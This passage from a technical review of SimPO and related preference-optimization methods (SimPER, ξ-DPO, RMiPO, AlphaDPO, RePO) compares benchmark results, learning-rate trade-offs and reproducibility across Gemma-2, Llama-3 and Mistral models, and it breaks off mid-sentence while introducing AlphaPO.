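Researchers still used AlpacaEval 2 to compare training methods in 2026, including Gorbatovski and colleagues and Im and colleagues in their papers for that year's ICML, a leading machine-learning conference. This use is reasonable when every method starts from the same model and the report includes response lengths and results from a second judge. AlpacaEval 2 and Arena-Hard are much less useful for ranking current models because their baselines are versions of GPT-4 from 2023.

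## The Gemma-2 and Llama-3 checkpoints and what the training cost them

The best-known model trained with SimPO is Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO, which Meng and colleagues built on Google's instruction-tuned Gemma-2-9B-it and released in the summer of 2024. They followed the recipe of the Instruct settings, generating up to five responses per prompt with Gemma-2 and ranking them with ArmoRM, which gave about 50,000 pairs. In their conference slides, Meng and colleagues put the training at 16 GPU-hours on H100s. The *gemma-2-9b-it-SimPO Model Card*, by Meng, Xia and Chen, gives 100 minutes on eight H100s, or about 13 GPU-hours. Neither figure seems to include generating and scoring as many as 250,000 responses.

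They also trained the same starting model with DPO. The table compares the two trained models with the original on GSM8K and on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge in dozens of subjects. Both benchmarks were run with ZeroEval, a public evaluation suite.

| | Gemma-2-9B-it | With DPO | With SimPO |
|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled (%) | 51.1 | 67.8 | 72.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw (%) | 38.1 | 65.4 | 65.9 |
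| Arena-Hard (%) | 40.8 | 58.9 | 59.1 |
| GSM8K (%) | 87.4 | 88.5 | 88.0 |
| MMLU (%) | 72.7 | 72.2 | 72.2 |
| Length, AlpacaEval 2 | 1,571 | 2,016 | 1,833 |
| Length, Arena-Hard | 545 | 717 | 693 |
| Length, GSM8K | 395 | 392 | 341 |
| Length, MMLU | 515 | 624 | 441 |

DPO achieved most of the same improvement. SimPO raised the length-controlled win rate by 21.3 points, and DPO raised it by 16.7. The two models are within half a point of each other on Arena-Hard and the raw win rate. SimPO's main advantage is that its AlpacaEval 2 responses are 9% shorter than the DPO model's, though they are still 17% longer than the starting model's.

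Meng and colleagues report three SimPO runs at different learning rates and one DPO run. All three SimPO runs beat DPO on the length-controlled win rate, by 3.2 to 4.6 points. On Arena-Hard, the two unreleased SimPO runs scored 58.3%, slightly below DPO.

### What Chatbot Arena users preferred

Meng and colleagues used only automatic metrics during development, then submitted the SimPO model to Chatbot Arena, which ranks models by users' votes. On September 16, 2024, it ranked 25th overall and first among models with fewer than 10 billion parameters, while the original Gemma-2-9B-it ranked 36th. The ranking is a useful check because it reflects human votes that weren't used to tune the model. It doesn't show whether users would have preferred SimPO to DPO, because the reported result doesn't include a DPO model.

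A rank doesn't show how large the improvement was, but Arena ratings allow a rough estimate. Meng and colleagues describe the SimPO model as on par with Gemma-2-27B-it in user votes. Google's report, *Gemma 2* (2024), gives Arena ratings of 1,218 for the 27-billion-parameter model and 1,187 for the 9-billion one. A 31-point lead means winning about 54% of direct comparisons.

GPT-4 Turbo's verdicts imply a much larger gain. Against the same opponent, the raw win rate on AlpacaEval 2 rose from 38.1% to 65.9%. Under the Bradley-Terry model, the new checkpoint would then beat the original about 76% of the time. The prompts differ and "on par" is a loose description, so the two percentages aren't strictly comparable. Still, users seem to have noticed a real but modest improvement.

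User votes also depend on style. LMSYS (2024), which then ran Chatbot Arena, recalculated its rankings to control statistically for answer length and the number of headings, bold phrases and list items, and some models changed rank. The SimPO model writes longer answers than the original on both chat benchmarks, so style could explain part of its rise in the rankings. The SimPO paper reports only its rank without these controls.

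### The Llama-3 trade-off

After releasing the Llama-3 checkpoints, Meng and colleagues received many reports that the models had become worse at specific tasks, including GSM8K and MMLU. They responded by training Llama-3-8B-Instruct again at lower learning rates. The table sets these runs beside the Gemma-2 ones, with all scores in percent:

| | Learning rate | AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | GSM8K | MMLU |
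|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3-8B-Instruct | – | 26.0 | 78.5 | 61.7 |
| SimPO | 4 × 10⁻⁷ | 38.8 | 77.9 | 62.6 |
| SimPO | 5 × 10⁻⁷ | 44.6 | 77.0 | 62.3 |
| SimPO, released | 10⁻⁶ | 53.7 | 57.4 | 54.9 |
| Gemma-2-9B-it | – | 51.1 | 87.4 | 72.7 |
| SimPO | 6 × 10⁻⁷ | 71.7 | 88.3 | 72.2 |
| SimPO, released | 8 × 10⁻⁷ | 72.4 | 88.0 | 72.2 |
| SimPO | 10⁻⁶ | 71.0 | 87.4 | 71.5 |

On Llama-3, training at a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷ achieved two thirds of the gain on AlpacaEval 2 while losing 1.5 points on GSM8K and none on MMLU. Doubling the rate added another 9.1 points on AlpacaEval 2 but took away 19.6 on GSM8K and 7.4 on MMLU. The released checkpoint is the one with the highest chat score, but the 5 × 10⁻⁷ run would have been a better choice for a general-purpose assistant. No run used a rate between these two, so it is unknown where the damage begins.

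Gemma-2 shows no trade-off between math ability and chat score. Its GSM8K score never fell below the starting model's, and its largest loss on MMLU was 1.2 points. The highest learning rate gave slightly lower scores on everything, including chat.

### Why the GSM8K figures differ

The SimPO paper contains two sets of GSM8K and MMLU scores for the released Llama-3 model with ArmoRM labels. One set comes from ZeroEval, as above, and the other follows the Hugging Face Open LLM Leaderboard, which puts five solved examples before each question.

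| | Starting model | SimPO | Change |
|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K, no examples (ZeroEval) | 78.5 | 57.4 | −21.1 |
| GSM8K, five examples | 68.7 | 55.7 | −13.0 |
| MMLU, no examples (ZeroEval) | 61.7 | 54.9 | −6.8 |
| MMLU, five examples | 67.1 | 66.5 | −0.6 |

The loss on GSM8K is large either way. The loss on MMLU almost disappears in the five-example version, which only compares the probabilities the model gives to the four answer letters. In ZeroEval, the model has to write out its reasoning and a final answer in a fixed format. SimPO training therefore seems to have preserved most of the model's knowledge but made the model worse at writing a usable answer. Some of the ZeroEval errors could be formatting failures, but the paper doesn't separate those from wrong answers.

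Meng and colleagues warn in their code repository that a later version of the Llama-3 tokenizer sometimes puts two start-of-text markers before the prompt instead of one, which can change these scores.

The five-example tests cover all the original settings. TruthfulQA, in the last three columns, consists of questions that invite common misconceptions:

| | GSM8K: start | GSM8K: DPO | GSM8K: SimPO | TruthfulQA: start | TruthfulQA: DPO | TruthfulQA: SimPO |
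|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 21.8 | 22.2 | 40.4 | 53.1 | 50.7 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 40.5 | 40.3 | 35.3 | 66.8 | 66.7 | 68.4 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 38.7 | 31.5 | 45.3 | 53.5 | 59.5 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, PairRM labels | 68.7 | 49.8 | 50.7 | 51.7 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM labels | 68.7 | 54.5 | 55.7 | 51.7 | 56.3 | 63.9 |

SimPO lowered the GSM8K score every time, by 5 to 18 points. MMLU, measured the same way, never fell by more than 1.5.

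### What explains the losses

Meng and colleagues rely on a small learning rate, varied data and the robustness of large models instead of a KL penalty. In the Llama-3-Instruct runs, halving the learning rate prevented nearly all the damage. But a low rate doesn't guarantee that a model will keep its math ability. Llama-3-Base lost 15 points on GSM8K at 6 × 10⁻⁷, and Mistral-Base lost 6 at 3 × 10⁻⁷, the lowest rate in the search.

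The lack of a reference model can't be the main cause of SimPO's drop on Llama-3-Instruct, because DPO, which has one, lost slightly more with both sets of labels. DPO's reference model may not have constrained the policy much, though, because the values of β were small. SimPO lost 5 points more than DPO on Mistral-Instruct and 7 points more on Llama-3-Base, so a reference model might have helped there.

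To explain the drop in math scores, Meng and colleagues cite earlier research on DPO. A correct and an incorrect solution can differ by a single token, as in "2 + 2 = 4" and "2 + 2 = 5", and training can widen the gap between their probabilities without making the correct one more probable. They also list the training data, the tuning and a possible mismatch in the tests' chat template (the markers that separate the user's turn from the model's) as possible causes. These are plausible explanations for Llama-3, but none explains why Gemma-2 kept its score after training on the same prompts with the same loss function and reward model.

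Meng and colleagues suggest that the two starting models differ in some underlying property, but they leave the question open. It would help to know how far each model moved from its starting point, but they measured KL divergence only on Mistral-Base. The same learning rate can move two models by very different amounts. If Gemma-2 moved less than Llama-3, that would explain much of the contrast, but if it moved as far, the explanation would have to lie in the models themselves.

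Gemma-2 models can also lose math ability after SimPO training. In *The Anatomy of Alignment*, Ferrao, van der Lende and colleagues (2025) trained the smaller Gemma-2-2B-it with SimPO themselves, and its GSM8K score fell from 53.5% to 4.4%. They also confirmed that the released 9-billion-parameter checkpoint had kept its math ability, scoring 77.8% compared with 75.7% for the original. Different teams trained the two checkpoints with different settings, so the 2B model's drop may be due to poor tuning rather than model size.

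The checkpoints' MMLU scores are harder to interpret. The 9-billion-parameter model rose from 33.9% to 58.2% after SimPO training, but the original model, Gemma-2-9B-it, scores 72.7% in ZeroEval, and guessing gives 25%. The original probably scored low because its answers didn't fit the test format, and SimPO training probably changed the format of its answers more than its knowledge.

### Adding an SFT loss

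One remedy is the SFT term mentioned earlier:

$$\mathcal{L} = \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} - \lambda \, \mathbb{E}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

The constant λ sets the weight of the new term. The table gives fuller results from the test that Meng and colleagues ran on Llama-3-Instruct with the ArmoRM labels, with five examples per question for GSM8K and MMLU (scores in percent):

| | Starting model | SimPO | SimPO with SFT |
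|---|---|---|---|
| AlpacaEval 2, length-controlled | 26.0 | 53.7 | 41.4 |
| AlpacaEval 2, raw | 25.3 | 47.5 | 36.5 |
| GSM8K | 68.7 | 55.7 | 64.1 |
| MMLU | 67.1 | 66.5 | 66.7 |
| TruthfulQA | 51.7 | 63.9 | 60.5 |

The SFT term recovered about two thirds of the loss on GSM8K but removed nearly half of the gain on AlpacaEval 2. Lowering the learning rate looks like the better remedy. At 5 × 10⁻⁷, SimPO without the SFT term had a higher length-controlled win rate, 44.6%, and lost only 1.5 points on GSM8K. That loss was measured with ZeroEval, so it isn't directly comparable with the 4.6 points in this table, but ZeroEval showed the larger drop of the two evaluations for the released model. A smaller λ might also have given a better compromise.

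Results for the other methods in the SimPO paper show that an SFT term is neither necessary nor sufficient for keeping math ability. CPO, ORPO and SLiC-HF all include one, and with the ArmoRM labels they lowered GSM8K scores by at most two points. RRHF also includes one, but it lowered the score by 10 points with the same labels, and from 28.1% to 4.8% on Mistral-Base. KTO, which learns from responses labelled individually as good or bad, has no SFT term and lowered the score by only 2.3 points with the ArmoRM labels. In their repository, Meng and colleagues say only that an SFT loss can help in some cases.

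### What changed inside Gemma-2

Researchers have used the Gemma-2 checkpoint to study what preference training changes. In the conference poster *Beyond the Leaderboard*, Boughorbel, Dalvi and colleagues (2025) examine whether SimPO made Gemma-2-9B-it more capable or mainly improved the appearance of its answers. To compare which kinds of features differed between the original and the SimPO version, they used a crosscoder, a network that learns one shared set of features to describe the internal activations of two models.

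Boughorbel and colleagues report that features related to following instructions increased most, by 151.7%. Those for multilingual ability and safety rose by 43.8% and 32.8%. Features for the model's references to itself fell by 44.1%, and those for managing hallucinations fell by 68.5%. These percentages describe internal features, whose labels are interpretations. The drop in hallucination features is a good reason to test the checkpoint for made-up facts, but it doesn't establish that the model produces more of them.

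Ferrao and colleagues froze Gemma-2-9B-it and used SimPO's loss to train a small adapter that could only turn features from a published collection up or down at one layer. The adapter raised the share of active features related to style and formatting by 256% and lowered the share related to concepts such as honesty and safety by 54%. When they switched off its control over 1,889 style features, the loss rose from 2.46 to 3.21. Doing the same for 2,920 features related to honesty, safety and similar concepts raised the loss only to 2.67.

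This suggests that formatting is an easy way to lower SimPO's loss on UltraFeedback, which fits the doubts about judges that reward structure. It is weaker evidence about the released checkpoint, because the adapter ruined the model. The length-controlled win rate, with Gemini 2.5 Flash as the judge, fell from 34.7% to 0.2%, and the GSM8K score fell to zero. Lowering the learning rate in early runs did little to make the text more coherent, so a small learning rate evidently isn't enough to prevent collapse when training can only adjust one layer. Full fine-tuning can spread smaller changes over the whole network, which may be why the released model still writes well.

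### Derived models and later use

The Beijing Academy of Artificial Intelligence (BAAI) used the SimPO recipe with its own preference data to train *Gemma2-9B-IT-Simpo-Infinity-Preference*. It started from Google's Gemma-2-9B-it, not from the SimPO checkpoint, and kept the same learning rate, batch size and number of passes. The hosting company Featherless lists a length-controlled win rate of 73.4% and an Arena-Hard score of 58.1% for the model, each about one point from the original SimPO model's score. A second organization was thus able to get nearly the same result with different data, at least on these two benchmarks.

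*Rethinking Mixture-of-Agents* (2025) tested a method in which one model writes several answers to a prompt and then combines them into a final one. It used the two best models on the AlpacaEval 2 leaderboard, both built on Gemma-2-9B-it. The method raised the score of Gemma-2-9B-it-SimPO from 72.4% to 75.0%, and the score of the other model, trained with WPO instead of SimPO, from 76.7% to 78.5%.

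Use has since declined. In March 2026, the model card listed 1,326 downloads in the previous month, 24 fine-tuned versions and 37 merges, which combine the weights of several models. By August, the monthly figure had fallen to 414, according to Meng and colleagues' list of released models on Hugging Face. The DPO counterpart had 11 downloads and the Llama-3-Instruct SimPO model with ArmoRM labels had 65. The SFT model that the Llama-3-Base experiments started from had 628, and the ArmoRM-labelled Llama-3 dataset had 654. People probably use the collection mostly for experiments on new training methods. These counts exclude copies hosted elsewhere, such as Ollama's *gemma2-9b-simpo*. That set of mostly compressed versions for personal computers had about 11,200 downloads in total by April 2026.

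Developers also still train new models with SimPO, and the results aren't always good. The card for *oellm-9b-256k-simpo* on Hugging Face describes an experimental multilingual model from an OpenEuroLLM post-training project. Its developer started from an SFT model with 9 billion parameters and trained it for 1,500 steps on multilingual exam questions, using β = 2.0, γ = 0.5 and a learning rate of 5 × 10⁻⁷. This took about 43 GPU-hours on the LUMI supercomputer. On 1,368 held-out examples, the results were:

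| | SFT model | After SimPO |
|---|---|---|
| Overall (%) | 23.2 | 21.6 |
| Instruction-following (%) | 63.2 | 59.2 |
| Questions about a given text (%) | 58.6 | 53.9 |
| Reasoning and math (%) | 5.9 | 0.0 |

On a separate set of Swedish prompts, the answers became 21% shorter and some were less repetitive, but they still contained factual and basic arithmetic errors. Near the end of training, the model ranked 77% of its training pairs correctly, so the loss worked as intended but did not make the model better at these tasks. The overall drop of 1.6 points could be due to chance. Exam answers are also very different from the model's own chat responses ranked by ArmoRM, and the starting model was much weaker than Gemma-2.

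### Truthfulness and safety

SimPO's loss has no term for honesty or safety, and Meng and colleagues note that UltraFeedback focuses mainly on helpfulness. They see the TruthfulQA scores as a hopeful sign. SimPO raised them in every setting, by as much as 14 points on Llama-3-Base, and beat DPO everywhere except Mistral-Base. But the Gemma-2 checkpoint scored 59.4% in tests by Ferrao and colleagues, slightly below the original model's 61.0%.

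TruthfulQA scores depend heavily on the test setup. *Gemma 2* reports 50.3% for the same original model, so the scores are mainly useful for comparisons within one study. The version used here measures how much probability a model gives to the true answers among those supplied. A model can do well on it and still invent facts in a long response, as the Llama-3 model did in its answer about Argentine pronunciation.

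Google tested the original Gemma-2-9B-it for toxic text and social bias before release. Neither Meng and colleagues nor Ferrao and colleagues report those tests for the SimPO version, or any test of whether it still refuses harmful requests. Developers can't assume that Google's safety results still apply, because SimPO training changed all the model's weights and ArmoRM chose the preferred answers. The OpenEuroLLM model has no completed safety evaluation either, according to its Hugging Face card.

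## SimPER and other ways to remove the hyperparameters

SimPO's original search covered 48 combinations of β, γ and the learning rate. Settings like these, which a developer chooses before training, are hyperparameters, and several research groups have tried to reduce their number. SimPER goes furthest. Its loss has no β, no γ and no reference model, so Xiao and colleagues call the method hyperparameter-free. With $\bar\pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ again standing for the geometric mean of a response's token probabilities (its inverse perplexity), the loss is the rejected response's mean minus the chosen one's:

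$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPER}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\bar\pi_\theta(y_l \mid x) - \bar\pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)\big]$$

In the worked pair, where the average log-probabilities are −0.8 for the chosen response and −1.0 for the rejected one, the loss is 0.368 − 0.449 = −0.081. The loss ranges from −1, when the chosen response is certain and the rejected one is impossible, to 1 in the reverse case. Multiplying the loss by β would only rescale the gradient, and the Adam optimizer would largely undo that.

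### How strongly SimPER pushes each response

Write $G_w$ and $G_l$ for the gradients of the two average log-probabilities, as before. SimPO multiplies both by the same weight $s$, while SimPER multiplies each by that response's own geometric mean:

$$\nabla_\theta \mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPER}} = -(\bar\pi_w G_w - \bar\pi_l G_l)$$

The table gives these weights for four pairs, with β = 2 and γ = 1 for SimPO. Adam rescales the updates, so the weights are mainly useful for comparing pairs within one method.

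| Average log-probability: chosen, rejected | SimPO, both responses | SimPER, chosen | SimPER, rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| −0.8, −1.0 (worked pair) | 0.65 | 0.45 | 0.37 |
| −0.8, −3.0 | 0.03 | 0.45 | 0.05 |
| −1.0, −0.8 (labels swapped) | 0.80 | 0.37 | 0.45 |
| −3.0, −3.0 | 0.73 | 0.05 | 0.05 |

In the second row, the rejected response is already improbable, and both methods nearly stop pushing it down. SimPO also stops pushing the chosen response up, whereas SimPER keeps pushing it up with the same weight as before.

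This makes it harder for the chosen response to lose probability. Its probability falls under SimPO when $G_w \cdot G_l$ exceeds $\|G_w\|^2$, but under SimPER only when $G_w \cdot G_l$ exceeds $\|G_w\|^2$ times the ratio of the two geometric means. That ratio is 1.22 for the worked pair and 9 for the pair in the second row.

For pairs in the wrong order, the effect reverses. With the labels swapped the ratio is 0.82, so SimPER is more likely than SimPO to lower the chosen response. It also learns little from pairs in which both responses are improbable, which could matter when the training text comes from other models. (Xiao and colleagues describe the ratio between the two gradients as constant, but it changes with the probabilities.)

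SimPER's training curves fit the favorable part of this analysis. On Mistral-7B and Llama-3-8B, chosen responses lost less probability under SimPER than under any plotted SimPO setting, and the gap between chosen and rejected responses still grew. On held-out text, the most common perplexity was about 1 lower with SimPER than with SimPO on Mistral-Base, and about 2 lower on Llama-3-Base.

### The total-variation theorem

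Xiao and colleagues also present a theorem that minimizing SimPER's loss approximately minimizes the total variation distance between the policy and the distribution of chosen responses. This distance is half the sum of the absolute differences between the two distributions' probabilities. It is 0 when they agree and 1 when they have no responses in common. SFT instead minimizes a KL divergence, which becomes very large if the policy gives almost no probability to some of the chosen responses, so SFT pushes the policy to cover them all. Such gaps increase total variation distance much less, so minimizing it lets the policy concentrate on the most common kinds of good response.

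The proof drops the averaging over length, and without it the result is not very informative. The total variation distance between the policy and a single chosen response is $1 - \pi_\theta(y_w \mid x)$, and the mean of this distance over the chosen responses is an upper bound on the distance in the theorem. In the worked pair, the chosen response's probability is $e^{-80}$, so its term equals 1, the largest possible total variation distance, to more than 30 decimal places.

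Restoring the averaging changes the term to 1 − 0.449 = 0.551, but this is no longer an upper bound, because the geometric mean is much larger than the response's actual probability. The bound also does not depend on the rejected response. The theorem therefore gives little reason to expect SimPER to beat SimPO.

### SimPER's reported results

Xiao and colleagues trained SimPER in the four settings from the SimPO paper, with PairRM labels in the Instruct settings. The table gives AlpacaEval 2 win rates and GSM8K scores in percent. The starting models' GSM8K scores come from Meng and colleagues.

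| | Length-controlled: SimPO | Length-controlled: SimPER | Raw: SimPO | Raw: SimPER | GSM8K: start | GSM8K: SimPO | GSM8K: SimPER |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 21.5 | 22.4 | 20.8 | 21.3 | 28.1 | 22.2 | 33.0 |
| Mistral-Instruct | 32.1 | 37.8 | 34.8 | 39.5 | 40.5 | 35.3 | 40.1 |
| Llama-3-Base | 22.0 | 25.2 | 20.3 | 22.9 | 46.3 | 31.5 | 51.0 |
| Llama-3-Instruct | 44.7 | 48.5 | 40.5 | 45.7 | 68.7 | 50.7 | 68.6 |

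SimPER avoided SimPO's drops in score on the math benchmark GSM8K, raising the score by nearly five points in the Base settings and leaving it almost unchanged in the Instruct settings. Xiao and colleagues suggest that SimPER does better because chosen responses keep more of their probability, which matters most when the chosen response is a correct solution.

Differences on most other tasks were smaller. On IFEval, which checks whether a model follows instructions such as word limits, SimPER led SimPO by 2 to 5 points. On TruthfulQA, it was 5 points behind SimPO with Llama-3-Instruct. When Pythia 2.8B was trained on Anthropic's dialogue data, GPT-4 preferred SimPER's answers to the dataset's chosen responses about 60% of the time, a higher rate than for SimPO, DPO or IPO.

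The SimPER paper's AlpacaEval 2 scores for SimPO and DPO match those in the SimPO paper to the decimal in all four settings. Xiao and colleagues say they tuned every baseline, but they probably took these scores from the earlier paper. If so, SimPER's lead also reflects any differences in how the two groups trained and evaluated their models.

One baseline row also looks like a copying error. For Mistral-Instruct, DPO and SimPO have identical scores on four tasks, including 35.25 on GSM8K and 68.40 on TruthfulQA. The SimPO paper reports these scores for SimPO, but lists 40.3 and 66.7 for DPO. With the SimPO paper's figure, DPO is level with SimPER on GSM8K in that setting.

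Better labels improve results more than the new loss does. On Llama-3-Instruct, SimPER reached 48.5%, almost the same as DPO with ArmoRM labels (48.2%), while SimPO reached 53.7% with those labels.

In one sample answer, Mistral-Base trained with SimPER responds to a request for an escargot recipe with 14 steps, but leaves out putting the snails into the shells. The judge, GPT-4 Turbo, preferred this answer to the SimPO model's shorter recipe, which includes that step. Xiao and colleagues present the SimPER answer as better structured.

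### What the ablations test

Xiao and colleagues trained SimPER on the two Base models without dividing by length, and scores fell on most tasks. They conclude that length normalization helps, but this version may hardly have trained at all. Without the division, the weight on each response is its full probability, such as $e^{-80}$, so all but the shortest responses contribute almost nothing. The scores are close to those of the SFT models before preference training:

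| | GSM8K: SFT model | GSM8K: no normalization | TruthfulQA: SFT model | TruthfulQA: no normalization |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Base | 28.1 | 28.7 | 40.4 | 40.6 |
| Llama-3-Base | 46.3 | 44.3 | 45.3 | 46.9 |

SimPER needs the division by response length to have a usable gradient, whether or not the data have a length bias. In a second ablation, adding a reference model lowered GSM8K on Llama-3-Base from 51.0% to 45.2% and TruthfulQA from 62.6% to 50.8%, though a few other tasks improved slightly. Xiao and colleagues did not run either ablation on AlpacaEval 2.

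### Reruns of SimPER

"No hyperparameters" refers only to SimPER's loss. Xiao and colleagues still searched four learning rates for every method: 3 × 10⁻⁷, 5 × 10⁻⁷, 6 × 10⁻⁷ and 10⁻⁶. That means four runs for SimPER and 48 for SimPO, a large saving if SimPER's results hold up.

When Fan and colleagues retrained SimPER on Mistral-Instruct, its length-controlled win rate was 24.3%, compared with the published 37.8%, and its raw win rate was 29.3%, compared with 39.5%. SimPO, which SimPER was meant to improve on, scored higher in their comparison, at 30.2%. They attribute SimPER's weaker result to its lack of a margin.

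They used a single learning rate, 6 × 10⁻⁷, which was one of the four in Xiao and colleagues' search. They had also used it for their own competing method. Either another rate works far better and SimPER is very sensitive to its one remaining setting, or the published score is hard to reproduce. Running all four rates would show which.

*Intrinsic Mutual Information as a Modulator for Preference Optimization* (Liao, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) lists SimPER's original AlpacaEval 2 scores unchanged and shares an author with the SimPER paper, so the agreement isn't independent confirmation. Its scores on six other tasks differ from the originals. On those tasks, SimPER averaged 17.7% on Mistral-Instruct and 23.6% on Llama-3-Instruct, almost the same as SimPO's 17.6% and 23.7%. SimPER was behind DPO on IFEval for both models, whereas Xiao and colleagues had it ahead. The six tasks did not include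 GSM8K, where SimPER's original gain was largest. Liao and colleagues also describe SimPER's training stability as relatively limited.

### ξ-DPO and the initial gap distribution

Fan and colleagues' own method, ξ-DPO, keeps one constant and reads its value off the training data. Let $a_w$ and $a_l$ be the two average log-probabilities. ξ-DPO divides their difference by the size of their sum, so any β would cancel:

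$$m = \frac{a_w - a_l}{|a_w + a_l|}, \qquad \mathcal{L}_{\xi\text{-DPO}} = \mathbb{E}\Big[\text{LeakyReLU}(\xi - m)^2\Big]$$

The ratio $m$ lies between −1 and 1, and ξ is its target. LeakyReLU leaves positive numbers unchanged and shrinks negative ones to a small fraction of their size, so a pair that has passed the target has almost no effect. Training treats the denominator as a constant. In the worked pair, $m$ = 0.2/1.8 = 0.11. A pair with averages of −1 and −3 has the same ratio, 0.5, as one with averages of −10 and −30.

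To choose ξ, Fan and colleagues compute $m$ for every pair under the starting model and take the 95th percentile for low-gap data or the 99.9th for high-gap data. They classify data as low-gap or high-gap based on the strength of the reward model.

| Data | Their label | 95th percentile of $m$ | 99th percentile of $m$ | Percentile used | ξ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral-Instruct, PairRM | high-gap | 0.23 | 0.41 | 99.9th | 0.45 |
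| Llama-3-Instruct, PairRM | high-gap | 0.33 | 0.60 | 99.9th | 0.90 |
| Llama-3-Instruct, ArmoRM | low-gap | 0.35 | 0.64 | 95th | 0.35 |
| Gemma-2, ArmoRM | low-gap | 0.28 | 0.63 | 95th | 0.28 |

The measured gaps don't match the labels. The two Llama-3 datasets have nearly the same distribution, with slightly larger gaps in the one labeled low-gap, and the Mistral data have the smallest gaps. A developer can't tell from the distribution which percentile to use and has to rely on a judgment about the reward model.

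The recommended range is the 90th to 95th percentile for low-gap data and the 97th to 99.9th for high-gap data. Scores changed by about one point within each range, but misjudging which range applies can lower them much more. With the 99.9th percentile on the ArmoRM-labelled Llama-3 data, the length-controlled win rate fell from 57.5% to 19.2%, below the starting model's 24.0%, and the model repeated itself. On Mistral-Instruct, the 95th percentile lowered the rate from 33.2% to 29.3%, slightly below SimPO's.

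To reach a target of 0.90, the rejected response's average log-probability has to be 19 times as far below zero as the chosen one's. If the chosen response stays at −0.8 per token, the rejected one has to fall to −15.2. Almost no pair can reach this target, so training keeps pushing the two log-probabilities apart for nearly every pair. This worked with the PairRM labels, but the corresponding setting caused the collapse on the ArmoRM data.

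With the recommended percentiles, ξ-DPO beat SimPO by 1.9 to 3.3 points in length-controlled win rate on all four datasets. In a test on writing database queries, where running the query shows whether it is correct, ξ-DPO reached 69.0% and SimPO 68.7%, up from 51.0% before training. SimPO kept its original settings for this test.

### Margins that differ from pair to pair

Liao and colleagues keep SimPO's loss in their method, RMiPO, but compute a margin for each pair from pointwise mutual information (PMI). This is a response's log-probability given the prompt minus its log-probability without the prompt:

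$$\text{PMI}(y \mid x) = \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x) - \log \pi_\theta(y)$$

A stock phrase such as "That's a great question" is fairly probable after any prompt. Subtracting the second term leaves a measure of how closely the response depends on this prompt in particular. If Δ is the chosen response's PMI minus the rejected one's, the margin is

$$\gamma(x, y_w, y_l) = \gamma_{\min} + (\gamma_{\max} - \gamma_{\min}) \, e^{-\max(0, \Delta)}$$

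Pairs that the model already separates clearly by this measure get a small margin, and the rest get a large one. RMiPO uses no reference model, but it runs each response through the policy a second time without the prompt. Training took 6.75 hours, compared with 6.17 for SimPO and nearly 8 for DPO.

Liao and colleagues describe RMiPO as needing no manual tuning beyond the learning rate, but its loss has three constants, fixed at β = 2.0, γ_min = 0.3 and γ_max = 1.6. The values of γ_min and γ_max are the ends of the range of γ that Meng and colleagues searched when tuning SimPO.

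In practice, the formula should mostly produce either a margin of 1.6 or a much smaller one. Liao and colleagues compute PMI over the whole response, so Δ is a difference between sums over hundreds of tokens and should usually be far from zero. The margin is 1.6 at any negative Δ and falls to 0.31 by Δ = 5. Yet they report that margins on Llama-3-Instruct cluster near 1.4, which would require a Δ of only about 0.17.

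Their sensitivity test raises a bigger doubt about the adaptive margin. It gives length-controlled win rates in percent for different limits on the margin, here beside SimPO's published scores:

| Range of the margin | Mistral-Instruct | Llama-3-Instruct |
|---|---|---|
| 0 to 2 | 38.5 | 50.4 |
| 0.3 to 1.6 (standard) | 38.1 | 49.1 |
| 0.5 to 1.4 | 37.4 | 48.3 |
| 1.0 to 1.2 | 36.9 | 47.5 |
| SimPO, tuned constant | 32.1 | 44.7 |

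With a range of 1.0 to 1.2, the margin is nearly constant, and the method is close to ordinary SimPO. It still beats SimPO's published scores by 4.8 and 2.8 points, which is most of RMiPO's full lead of 6.0 and 4.4. Much of that lead probably comes from differences in training or evaluation rather than the mutual information. Such differences would also explain why Liao and colleagues got 30.5% on Mistral-Instruct when they ran SimPO without length normalization, while Meng and colleagues got 19.1%.

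AlphaDPO (also written α-DPO), by Wu and colleagues, brings back the reference model to set its margins. According to Liao and colleagues' summary, the margin is γ + αM*, where M* is DPO's standardized reward gap and α controls the gap's influence. The loss therefore has three constants, β, γ and α. In Liao and colleagues' comparison, AlphaDPO took about 10 hours to train, the longest of the methods they tested.

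AlphaDPO gives a larger margin to pairs that training has already separated more than average. RMiPO does roughly the opposite, giving clearly separated pairs a smaller margin and ambiguous pairs the largest. Sun and colleagues, whose method γ-PO also varies the margin by pair, argue that near-ties shouldn't have large margins, which also conflicts with RMiPO's rule. The reported scores for AlphaDPO and RMiPO are both higher than SimPO's on the Instruct models, so neither result is strong evidence for that method's theory of which pairs need a large margin.

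### A sharp cut-off and other reward shapes

*RePO* removes β by replacing SimPO's logistic loss with a ReLU, which is zero for negative inputs and leaves positive ones unchanged:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RePO}} = \mathbb{E}\big[\max(0, \; \gamma - (a_w - a_l))\big]$$

Here γ is a gap in average log-probability, so it corresponds to SimPO's γ/β. At γ = 0.5, the worked pair, with a gap of 0.2, has a loss of 0.3. Every pair with a gap below γ has the same weight, and every pair with a gap above γ has none. SimPO's weights approach this limit as β grows. RRHF's ranking term is the same loss with γ = 0.

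An experiment with SimPO supports letting β grow. On Llama-3 and Gemma-2, raising β from 1 to 10 with the per-token margin fixed improved the AlpacaEval 2 score, though the gains shrank at higher values. RePO performed about as well as SimPO with a large β. In a run with γ = 0.4, the share of pairs above the cut-off rose from 48% to 58% between steps 200 and 400 of 467, so roughly half the data had no effect on the updates at that stage.

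γ still matters. The *RePO* paper calls performance highly sensitive to it, with scores that rise and then fall as γ goes from 0 to 1. It also reports that γ = 0.5 was enough to match SimPO on Llama, Mistral and Gemma models. Lowering γ from 1.0 to 0.2 during training worked better than keeping it fixed, but this adds another constant. Applying the cut-off to DPO, with its reference model, raised the Arena-Hard score on Gemma-2 from 58.8% to 64.2%, a larger gain than over SimPO.

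Gupta, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *AlphaPO*, change the shape of the reward and add a constant instead of removing one:

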